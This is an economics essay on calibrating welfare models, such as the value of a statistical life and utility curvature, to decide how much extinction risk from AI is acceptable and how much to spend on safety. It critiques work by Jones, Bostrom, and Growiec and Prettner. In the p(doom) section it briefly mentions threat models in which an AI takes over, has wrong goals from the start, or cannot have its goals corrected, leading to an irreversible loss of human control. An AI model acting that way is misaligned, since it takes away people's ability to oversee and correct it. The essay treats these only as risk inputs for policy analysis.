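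Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the future unless someone mentions it. The sterilization result is less certain than the others because the American figure did not differ significantly from the 19% in the basic version.

Most answers to the basic version fit the additive models, in which killing 80% is four times as bad as killing the remaining 20%. But the question would reveal extra weight on the last deaths only if that weight were very large. Someone who thought each of the last deaths was three times as bad as each of the others would still say that the first 80% mattered more. The answers therefore don't rule out a substantial extra loss from extinction. They also concern catastrophes that are certain to happen, so they don't show whether people would prefer Plan A to Plan B.

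The bottom row of the table is closest to what many economic models of AI risk assume, since in those models humanity becomes much richer if it survives. Most participants agreed with Parfit in that case. However, they read about a future without war, crime or depression, which involves much more than high consumption.

Survey answers about extinction also change easily. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to become society's highest priority, and the median answer was 20%. Another group first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million. Their median for human extinction was 9.5%, yet they gave extinction about the same priority over other social problems as the first group did. Because one extra question roughly halved the median, these answers are a poor basis for calibrating a model.

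### When everyone alive will die anyway

The arguments so far mostly suggest that the additive models understate how bad extinction would be. But the people counted in those models will all die eventually, with or without AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a fatal illness than like playing Russian roulette.

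Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence might cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be one third.

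The utility constant ū doesn't affect this result, because both sides of the comparison are years of life and flow utility cancels if it is positive and stays the same. Even a very high VSL would leave the limit at 97%. But discounting lowers the limit a lot. If we treat the 40 years as a constant death rate of 2.5% a year and add the discount rate to both death rates, the limit is 69% at a 1% discount rate and 44% at 3%.

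A 97% risk of extinction leaves average life expectancy unchanged because a small chance of a very long life offsets the near certainty that everyone would die at once. A person who valued her thousandth extra year less than her tenth would refuse that risk. Bostrom's later models account for the declining value of extra years and also let the risk fall while safety research continues. In his basic timing model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, but it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

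The conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future people. Suppose the world always has N people, because births fall when lives get longer. Total utility is then N × u a year whether each person lives 80 years or 1,400. A planner who counted everyone equally and didn't discount would see no gain from longer lives, so she would accept no extinction risk to get them. Jones finds a large gain from life extension even when future people count, but in that model births continue at the same rate, so the population grows.

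Bostrom left the analysis of future generations for later work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, though it might be part of a more plausible one. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The comparison with surgery also has a weakness unrelated to future generations. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company or government that launched a superintelligence would take the risk for everyone, including people who would have refused.

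### Can the constant value a life that hasn't begun?

A planner who does count future people needs a value for their lives. Adhami and colleagues use the constant they derived from the American VSL. They measure the growth of a country's total welfare as

v(c) × population growth + growth in consumption per person.

One percentage point of population growth therefore counts as much as v(c) points of consumption growth. Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew by 1.8% a year in Mexico and 2.9% in Germany. But Mexico's population grew much faster, so its welfare by this measure grew by 8.6% a year and Germany's by 3.7%. Across 101 countries, population growth accounts for about two thirds of welfare growth on average. The results depend a good deal on the VSL, and halving it lowers American welfare growth from 6.5% to 4.2% a year.

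A population can grow because people live longer or because more are born. The VSL applies fairly directly to longer lives. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) set out how to separate the two sources of growth in *Supplemental Appendix for Population and Welfare*. For births, they assume that a person would value a chance of being born as much as she values the same proportion of her lifespan.

This assumption is open to doubt because the VSL may accurately measure how bad it is to lose a life and still be the wrong measure of how good it is to create one. It is estimated from the behaviour of people who are already alive. The roofer has friends, plans and a fear of dying, and part of her VSL reflects what her death would interrupt. Someone who is never conceived has no plans to interrupt, and she can't pay for a chance to exist, so nobody can observe her willingness to pay.

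Public opinion only weakly supports valuing the creation of a life as much as saving one. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. The survey by Jamison and colleagues found nearly equal neutral points, but these mark only where a life starts to have value. A life well above that point could still be worth more to save than to create.

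The best argument for using the same value comes from axioms that Adhami et al. describe. One is that a change is an improvement if it benefits some people in a fixed population and harms none. Another is that society doesn't prefer inequality. A third is that adding a person who values her life, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make the world worse. With some technical conditions, these axioms imply that a planner should add up everyone's utility, including that of new people.

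Accepting them means also accepting what Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion": a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are very good. With Bea's utility function, 18 people who each consume $6,000 a year count for as much as one who consumes $40,000. Adhami and colleagues reply that they apply the total view only to births and deaths that actually happened between 1960 and 2019, and don't need it to hold for every imaginable population. That is a reasonable defence of their growth figures, but it doesn't help a model of extinction, which has to compare a whole future population with none.

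A modeller can keep this dispute out of ū by giving future lives a separate weight, w. If w is 1, creating a life is as valuable as saving a similar one, and if w is 0, creating a life has no value. In Jones's 2025 example with one future person for each present one, the loss from extinction is 1 + 2w times the loss to people now alive, so it is twice that loss if w is one half and three times if w is 1. Evidence about what people will pay to avoid their own deaths can help set ū, but it can't determine w.

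## How the calibration changes the acceptable risk of extinction

The constant ū affects a decision about AI through the life-year ratio, v. Dividing a VSL by a person's remaining years gives a ratio for the United States between about 4.5 and 11, depending on the discount rate and the measure of consumption. Satisfaction surveys are consistent with ratios from about 3 to well above 10. Jones uses 6 throughout, so we can solve his two models again with other ratios to see how much the acceptable risk changes.

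### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simpler model, a society decides in advance how many years to run a dangerous AI. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. The society runs the AI as long as the yearly risk of extinction, δ, multiplied by v is smaller than the growth rate, g. Suppose that growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, a figure that Jones calls "completely made up".

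When γ is 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, so a society that starts will eventually want to stop. It stops when consumption reaches the level at which

v(c) = g/δ.

Here g/δ is 10. With log utility, v is 6 + log c, so log consumption has to rise by 4 for v to reach 10. That takes 40 years and makes people 55 times richer, roughly the gap between the United States and the poorest countries today. The chance that everyone dies during those years is 33%. With a curvature of 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. The society then stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

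The next table changes only today's life-year ratio and keeps the growth rate and the yearly risk the same. The row for a ratio of 6 matches Jones's results.

| Life-year ratio today | Total risk if γ = 1 | Total risk if γ = 2 | Total risk if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| 4.5 | 42% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 33% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 18% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is zero at every curvature because the decision to start doesn't depend on curvature. A society starts if v is below g/δ today, and γ only affects how long it continues.

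This makes the model very sensitive to v near the starting point. At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5 and a society with a ratio of 6 never switches the AI on. With a ratio of 4.5 and log utility, it runs the AI for five years and accepts a total risk of 9.5%. With the same ratio and a curvature of 2, it runs the AI for about ten months. Jones's newer consumption figure is enough to lower the ratio from 6 to 4.5, without any new evidence about the value of life.

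The model also assumes that consumption stops growing when the AI is off, which makes AI look better than it should. The Effective Altruism Forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and lets the risk arrive over time. In one case, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, because AI adds only eight percentage points of growth and extinction destroys the ordinary growth that would have come later. With log utility, a 1% yearly risk and a 4% discount rate, the society should turn the AI on only if v is below 7.5, compared with 10 in the simpler model.

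### A single gamble

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time gamble. If society adopts AI, everyone dies at once with probability δ. If they survive, they enjoy faster growth for ever. The acceptable risk, δ*, is the probability that makes the two options equally good:

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI if everyone survives).

The model discounts the future at an effective rate r, which is the discount rate on utility minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. Jones sets both r and g₀, the growth rate without AI, at 2%.

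With a curvature of 2 and a ratio of 6, an AI that immediately makes consumption unlimited raises flow utility to 7 forever, with a discounted value of 7/0.02 = 350 per person. Without AI, flow utility starts at 6, one unit below its ceiling of 7, and the shortfall shrinks by 2% a year as consumption grows. The discounted value of the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so welfare without AI is 350 − 25 = 325. The planner is indifferent when (1 − δ) × 350 = 325, which gives an acceptable risk, δ, of 7.1%.

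For any curvature above 1, the same steps give

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/r).

The first factor is the one-in-seven limit from the earlier example in which AI makes consumption unlimited overnight. The second factor, one half here, corrects for the fact that people would have become richer anyway, so AI brings part of that gain forward.

Jones calculated the acceptable risk for two kinds of growth, with and without a fall in the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year:

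| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With log utility, the highest acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption is 100% whatever the value of v, because the utility gain is infinite. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

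Here is what happens to the gamble when we change v and leave death rates alone:

| Life-year ratio | γ = 1, 10% growth | γ = 1.5, 10% growth | γ = 2, 10% growth | γ = 2, unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 17% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 36% | 10% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 27% | 6.7% | 3.1% | 4.5% |

Raising the ratio from 3 to 10 cuts the acceptable risk to between about a third and a half of its original level. Raising the curvature from 1 to 2, with v fixed at 6, cuts it to about a seventh. Even within the curvature range that best fits the evidence on incomes and health spending, 1.2 to 1.8, the acceptable risk for 10% growth falls from 20% to 6%. Better evidence about curvature would therefore improve the model's precision more than better evidence about the VSL.

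The discount rate affects both factors in the formula, but Jones applies it inconsistently, discounting the future in the gamble while dividing the VSL by 40 undiscounted years. If the birth rate is 1% a year, his figures imply that people discount utility at 2%. A 40-year-old with those preferences and a VSL of $10 million has a ratio of about 9, even after we allow for 2% growth in her consumption. Applying Jones's own assumptions to both parts of the calculation therefore lowers the limit for unlimited consumption modestly, from 7.1% to about 5%.

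### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's table, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from single digits to about 30%. The effect of v also nearly disappears. With unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk is 34%, 30% and 28% for v of 3, 6 and 10.

This is because a longer life and an avoided extinction both consist of extra years of flow utility, u(c). When the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and a constant stream of utility becomes worth a third more. For that gain alone, a planner would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction, since a 75% chance of four thirds of the original value is worth the same as the original. Raising ū increases the value of the lives at risk and of the added years by the same proportion, so the limit would still be 25% even if v were infinite.

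The results are more extreme for a planner who cares more about the future. Jones lowers the effective discount rate to 0.55% without AI and 0.05% if AI halves the death rate. If AI doesn't affect mortality, the highest acceptable extinction risk with unlimited consumption and γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much as the future without it. No plausible v would change that ratio by much.

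These limits rely on Jones's constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when people live longer. He addresses this with a second example in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan then doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a 50% risk of extinction. But this planner still counts a larger population as a benefit. If births fell enough to keep the population constant, the limits for unlimited consumption would return to 12.5%, 7.1% and 4.5%. A modeller who uses the 30% figure should therefore defend the value placed on a larger population, which can't be derived from the VSL.

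*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), let AI change population growth directly. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the planner accepts a 52% risk of extinction. The blogger thought this too reckless and tried versions in which extra people add less and less to welfare. Multiplying each person's utility by the logarithm of the population lowered the acceptable risk to 36%, and using a more curved function lowered it to 8%.

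The 36% comes from the same kind of mistake as leaving out ū, because population needs a zero point just as consumption does. To simplify the algebra, harsimony set today's population to 1, on the grounds that rescaling utility changes nothing. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, so today's population has the same value as an empty world, and the planner has almost nothing to lose. If today's population is set to eight billion instead, its logarithm is 22.8. At a discount rate of 3%, doubling population growth from 1% to 2% would then raise total utility by only about 1.4%, which justifies an extinction risk of about 1.4%.

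Bostrom, who counts only people alive now, also allows for better lives after AI. He gives a year before AI a weight of q₀ and a year afterwards a weight of q₁, so his limit on the risk becomes

1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after AI. The two weights play the part of flow utility, which lets v back in. In the earlier example where AI adds 20 years to a life expectancy of 40, the limit was one third. If consumption also becomes unlimited and γ is 2, the limit rises to 50% for a ratio of 3, 43% for a ratio of 6 and 39% for a ratio of 10.

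In some of his calculations, Bostrom assumes that life after AI is twice as good as life now. Higher consumption alone couldn't achieve that for someone with Bea's utility function, since unlimited wealth would raise her flow utility by only a sixth. The rest would have to come from better health or something else outside the consumption term. That is possible, but the assumption wouldn't be based on the evidence used to set ū.

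### A zero point at subsistence

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner tolerate far smaller risks than Jones does. They don't use a VSL. They measure consumption as a multiple, C, of the minimum a person needs to survive, and use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ),

or log C when γ = 1. Utility is zero at the minimum, so it is positive for everyone above it. This avoids the negative utilities that Jones's calibration gives to poor people. But it also fixes the life-year ratio, which becomes

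v = (C^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ−1),

or log C when γ = 1. The answer now depends on how far above the minimum people are today.

We can work this out from their results. With log utility, their formula for the acceptable risk of immediate extinction comes to

[(g_AI − g₀)/ρ] / [log C + g_AI/ρ],

where g_AI is growth with AI. They set ordinary growth at 1.75%. For growth of 30% with AI and a discount rate of 3%, they report a limit of 45.4%. The numerator is 9.42, so log C has to be about 10.8, which makes today's consumption about 47,000 times the minimum. Their other entries for log utility give the same number.

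If people consume $47,000 a year, the minimum is one dollar a year, which nobody could survive on. The figure appears to be consumption in dollars, not divided by a realistic minimum. This does little harm with log utility, because a ratio of 10.8 is high but defensible. At higher curvatures, however, the ratio grows very large.

The table uses their growth and discount rates. It compares their limits with two other sets of limits, one for a minimum of $1,000 a year, assuming consumption of $40,000, and one for a ratio of 6 at every curvature.

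| Curvature | Their implied ratio | Their limit | Ratio if the minimum is $1,000 | Limit if the minimum is $1,000 | Limit if the ratio is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 45% | 3.7 | 69% | 59% |
| 1.5 | about 430 | 0.28% | 10.6 | 9.9% | 16% |
| 2 | about 47,000 | 0.001% | 39 | 1.4% | 7.8% |

A ratio of 47,000 would make a year of an American's life worth about $1.9 billion and put her VSL at around $75 billion, more than 5,000 times the top of Banzhaf's range. At a curvature of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner prefer, her VSL would be nearly $700 million.

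The paper gives the limit at 1.5 as "about 0.0028%" in one place and 0.28% in another. The correct figure is 0.28%, since the paper's table lists a probability of 0.0028 and the formula gives the same value.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that, with a realistic aversion to risk, a planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it were almost completely safe. They call their results robust to a wide variety of parameter choices. But when they raise the curvature from 1 to 1.5, they also raise the value of life by a factor of about 40, and going from 1.5 to 2 raises it by a further factor of more than 100. Jones separates the two effects by adjusting ū to keep v at 6. The limit on acceptable risk at a curvature of 1.5 is then 16%, so the planner would accept some AI systems that are far from safe.

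A worker's VSL may understate how bad it would be for humanity to end, but the arguments for that view don't explain why extinction should become a hundred times worse when γ rises from 1.5 to 2. It would be clearer to add any extra loss from extinction explicitly than to let it follow from a minimum of one dollar.

The same problem affects their results for delayed extinction. With a curvature of 1.5 and the same growth and discount rates, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after an AI takeover. A ratio of 6 reduces the wait to about 63 years. Someone who cares about later generations may find either number alarmingly low. Both result largely from the 3% discount rate, which gives a year of life two centuries from now less than 1/300 of the weight of a year today.

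They also write that more patient people would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. This is true of their results for log utility, where patient people give more weight to the enormous incomes of the distant future. With a curvature of 2, their table shows the opposite. Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% cuts the highest acceptable risk for 30% growth to about a sixth, because utility has a ceiling and patience therefore mostly adds weight to the future that extinction would destroy.

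### Rich and poor people face the same gamble

An extinction risk is the same for everyone, but the acceptable risk isn't. Suppose AI makes everyone's consumption unlimited and they all have Bea's utility function. With r and g₀ at 2%, the formula for a person who consumes c times the American average becomes

δ* = 1/(14c).

A person who consumes $20,000 a year would accept an extinction risk of up to 14%. The limit falls to 3.6% for someone who consumes $80,000 a year and to 0.07% for someone who consumes $4 million. If the risk is 10%, only people who consume less than about $28,600 a year would vote for the AI.

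With log utility and 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk of extinction varies much less between people. It is 46% for someone who consumes $4,000 a year and 30% for someone who consumes $400,000.

A planner who adds up everyone's utility gives more weight to the gains of the poor. If two people consume $20,000 and $60,000, their average is $40,000, but the planner would accept a 9.5% risk on their behalf, compared with 7.1% if both consumed $40,000. Using average consumption therefore makes the model more cautious than its own utility function implies. Extending the sum to the whole world would raise the acceptable risk much further, though at γ = 2 it would also bring back the absurd result that many poor people would be better off dead.

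All of this assumes that the poor share in the growth. A person who gets only the ordinary growth in consumption she would have had without AI should accept no added risk, however poor she is. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a related problem in which AI displaces people's income and they can't insure against the loss. In its model, households with larger shares of consumption are more exposed to displacement and have stronger reasons to veto AI. This gives the rich a second reason for caution, besides the high value they put on their lives.

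The decision-makers don't seem to behave as either theory predicts. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies may decide for everyone, and that these people's public careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Many of them are very rich. They may have a lower γ than most people, or they may believe that refusing to build the AI would do little to reduce their own risk because a rival would build it anyway. That belief would change the gamble, since they would be comparing their own risky AI with a rival's.

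### Comparing the limits with estimates of the risk

People who work on AI often state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner collected a range of them:

| Person or group | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | below 0.01% |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 10% to 20% |
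| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 70% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | above 95% |

They add that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with about three percentage points from AI. That figure may be too low, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival won't be alive to lose points. harsimony found a median of 25% among published estimates in 2024.

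With a curvature (γ) of 2, growth of 10% and no change in mortality, lowering v from 10 to 3 raises the acceptable risk from 3.1% to 8.7%. Most of the estimates in the table lie outside that range. A planner who agrees with the superforecasters would adopt AI at any of these values of v, and one who agrees with Bengio or Hinton would refuse it at all of them. The choice of v changes the decision only for a planner who puts the risk between about 3% and 9%. With log utility, the range is 27% to 50%, so a planner who agrees with Bengio would adopt AI. If γ stays at 2 but AI also halves the death rate, the range is about 28% to 32%, and the same planner would still adopt it.

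The comparison is rough because many of these estimates include the chance that nobody builds such an AI. The models use the risk if somebody does, which is higher. Growiec and Prettner illustrate a total risk of about 20% with four events that each have a 50% chance: transformative AI arrives, it takes over, its goals are wrong from the start, or its goals are sound at first but it can't correct them later. If the AI arrives, the risk is then 37.5%. For the superforecasters' estimate, Growiec and Prettner assume a 20% chance of arrival, which raises the risk from 0.38% to 1.9%. That is still below the range in which v matters, though the forecasters didn't supply this breakdown. Some estimates also count a permanent loss of human control as doom. If people survived it with lives worth living, the harm would be smaller than the models assume.

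Recent proposals to slow AI down limit the risk per unit of time, which suits Jones's first model better. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, analyses a suggestion by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each leading company at 1% a month, or about 12% a year. To justify one company running an AI at the cap, consumption would have to grow by about 72% a year with a ratio of 6, or 36% with a ratio of 3. Several companies at the cap would require even more growth. The cap is a compromise between danger and the fear of losing a lead to a rival, so it needn't match what a planner with no rivals would accept, but it is far looser than any limit in Jones's model with 10% growth.

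In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the risk of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, a period of about 18 months. Gan defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control and calculates that pausing development for safety research could reduce the risk to 8%. The 8% figure relies on judgements about how productive safety research would be, which nobody has measured. Gan reports the remaining risk and the cost to customers without converting one into the other.

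If we treat that catastrophe as extinction, the conversion requires a life-year ratio, v. At a curvature of 2 and with 10% growth, an 8% risk is acceptable only if v is below about 3.3. The risk is therefore unacceptable at Jones's ratio of 6 but acceptable at 3, the low end of the range from satisfaction surveys.

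## How much to pay to lower the risk of extinction

A society that can't or won't refuse AI can still pay to make it safer. The usual starting point is to multiply the risk by the value of a statistical life, which values removing a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. That is more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but Jones adds that people would have ten or twenty years to pay, so they would pay roughly 5% to 10% of their income a year.

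The time allowed for payment matters more than it might seem. For Bea, multiplication gives $96,000. Here is the most she would actually pay if the risk were immediate and she had 40 years to live:

| Bea pays over | Share of her consumption each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 71% | $28,000 |
| 10 years | 19% | $77,000 |
| 40 years | 5.7% | $91,000 |

When she can spread the payment over her whole life, multiplication is nearly right for a 1% risk. For larger risks it fails however long she has. To find the share s of consumption that she would give up permanently to avoid a risk δ, we set her utility after paying equal to her expected utility if she doesn't pay:

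7 − 1/(1−s) = (1−δ) × 6.

When curvature is 2, the solution is s = vδ/(1+vδ) for any life-year ratio v. The next table compares this solution with the simple product vδ and with the solutions for other curvatures, all at v = 6.

| Risk avoided | Simple product | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 37.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 300% | 95% | 75% | 62% |
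| 100% | 600% | over 99% | 86% | 72% |

In the bottom row, Bea pays until she reaches her consumption floor of $5,700 a year.

She would also demand far more to accept a risk than she would pay to avoid it. She would give up 37.5% of her consumption to avoid a 10% risk, but to accept the same risk she would want her consumption to triple permanently. She would not accept a risk above one in seven for any amount of consumption, yet she would give up only 46% of her consumption to avoid a one-in-seven risk.

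### The price of a life at gunpoint

*Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint* (Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour, 2021) estimates the last row of that table for real households. It defines the "gunpoint value" of life as the most a person would pay to avoid certain, immediate death. It fits a model to American data on consumption, investments, insurance and health spending, and estimates a gunpoint value of $251,000 and a VSL of $4.98 million, about 20 times as much.

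The gap arises because a person can't pay more than she has. Bea would pay $34,300 a year for 40 years, or $1.4 million, which is a seventh of her VSL. At any curvature, the most she could give up is her lifetime consumption of $1.6 million. A life-year ratio of 6 means her VSL is six times that. The VSL can exceed what she has because it adds up many people's small payments.

In this research, the VSL and the gunpoint value are each less certain than the gap between them. In the working paper of the same title, Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2018) had estimated the VSL at $8.35 million and the gunpoint value at $447,000, a ratio of about 19.

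John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser described two opposing effects of a large risk. Someone who will probably die anyway has little use for money, so she will pay more for each extra percentage point of survival. In the formula VSL = V/(p · u′(c)), this is the effect of a low p. But each payment leaves her poorer, which raises u′(c) and makes the next payment hurt more. They argued that the second effect is stronger when the change in risk is large, and the gunpoint estimates are consistent with this.

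*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) suggests that a person might pay much more than her VSL to avoid certain death. She may demand that much in compensation for accepting death, but hardly anyone could afford to pay that much to avoid it.

The gunpoint value of $251,000 per person mostly measures how much people own and earn, so it doesn't imply that a planner should value each person at that amount when the whole population is at risk. A planner with a budget needs to know when another dollar of safety spending stops being worthwhile, which depends on how much safety the dollar buys.

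### Jones's spending condition

In the 2025 model, a society has some years before a one-time extinction risk arrives. It spends part of its income, x, on safety and consumes the rest. Spending lowers the probability of extinction, δ(x), and survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much utility in lost consumption as it gains in expected survival. Jones writes this as

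s/(1−s) = η × δ × L,

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, and L is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. The formula closely resembles the one for health spending, h/c = η × v. With an η of 0.01, a risk of 1% and an L of 180, it gives 1.8% of GDP.

Both η and δ change as spending rises, so a fuller answer needs a formula for the risk. Jones assumes

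δ(x) = (1−φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. He sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half. He chooses α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Unlimited spending would lower it to 0.5%.

The risk arrives after ten years. By then a 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers the VSL from $10 million to $7.5 million. Discounting that amount at 1% a year gives about 120 times yearly consumption of $56,000.

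With a curvature of 2, he reports these results:

| Assumption | Best safety spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
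| As many future people count as present ones | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he drew the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, the risk from 0% to 2%, and the share of the risk that spending can remove from 0% to 100%. He varied the effectiveness of spending and the time until the risk arrives as well. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

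### The baseline costs more than it is worth

These figures are too high for a risk of 1%. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person 1.58 years' income, or about $88,000 at $56,000 a year. According to Jones's own results, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That reduction is worth only $25,000 to each person (a third of a percentage point of $7.5 million), even before discounting.

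The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. In the baseline, a period lasts ten years, and people give up consumption in each of those years. But the 120 in the calculation is measured in single years of consumption. The remaining life of an average American is worth only 12 ten-year periods of consumption. The calculation therefore counts a ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year.

We can solve the model again with matching units. The risk and the value of life enter the equation only as a product, so dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's figures are then right for risks ten times as large as the ones he attached to them:

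| Risk without safety spending | Jones's result | Result with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | not reported | 8.3% |
| 10% | not reported | 15.8% |
| 20% | not reported | 23.2% |

Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Below that, even the first dollars, which do the most good in this model, aren't worth spending. At a risk of 1%, they save statistical lives at about $16 million each, but a life ten years from now is worth about $7 million after discounting.

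In Jones's model, a society should spend nothing if the product of three numbers is below 1: the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years in which to spend, and what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP. His baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With matching units, the 10 drops out and the product is 0.3. By a rough calculation, spending nothing would then be best in more than four fifths of the simulations instead of a third.

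The claim that a selfish society should spend heavily to reduce a risk of only 1% doesn't hold, but the case for large spending does if the risk is higher. Jones cites Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Anyone who accepts those numbers and Jones's assumptions about effectiveness should still want to spend 8% to 16% of GDP a year.

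Counting future people also matters more after the correction, because it can determine whether any spending is worthwhile. At a risk of 1%, counting as many future people as present ones raises optimal spending from zero to 2.7% of GDP, though this is much less than Jones's 29.5%.

### The value of life matters more than curvature

How much a planner should spend on safety depends more on the life-year ratio than on the curvature, whereas the reverse is true of how much extinction risk to accept. In the table, the risk is 10%, the curvature is 2, the units match, and the VSL varies across Banzhaf's range for the United States.

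| VSL | Best safety spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| $2.4 million | 0.2% |
| $5 million | 8.3% |
| $10 million | 15.8% |
| $14 million | 19% |

Changing the curvature from 1 to 3 while holding the VSL at $10 million only lowers the best spending from 18% to 14%.

The curvature of utility, γ, matters little here because the spending model takes AI's arrival as given, so nobody has to decide how good it would be to become ten or a hundred times richer. Curvature affects only how quickly the loss in utility grows as people give up more of their present income. In these examples they give up at most about a fifth of it, which leaves them close enough to current American living standards for the different curves to agree. The VSL sets the value of everything the spending protects, so for a safety budget, whether $10 million is the right VSL matters more than the choice of γ.

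### Pandemics and asteroids

Jones also draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a death rate of around 0.3% and lost nearly 4% of GDP. He suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if the risk from AI is at least as large.

He had worked on this question earlier with Hall and Peter Klenow. In *Trading Off Consumption and Covid-19 Deaths* (2020), they assumed a death rate of 0.44% and found that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. Multiplying 0.44% by 180 years of consumption gives 79% of one year's consumption. The true figure should be lower, because most of the people Covid killed were old and had fewer years left, and because giving up so much consumption in one year is painful.

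The comparison with AI ignores the cost per life saved. A loss of 4% of GDP is about $3,400 per person. If it prevented deaths equal to 0.3% of the population, it cost about $1.1 million per life saved, well below a VSL of $10 million. In Jones's baseline for AI, the first dollars spent save lives at a cost of $16 million each. Two risks of the same size can therefore justify very different budgets. Jones acknowledges that the Covid response was short and that few people think its size was optimal. Nobody chose the 4% as a price for safety, and some of the loss would have happened without any policy because frightened people stayed at home.

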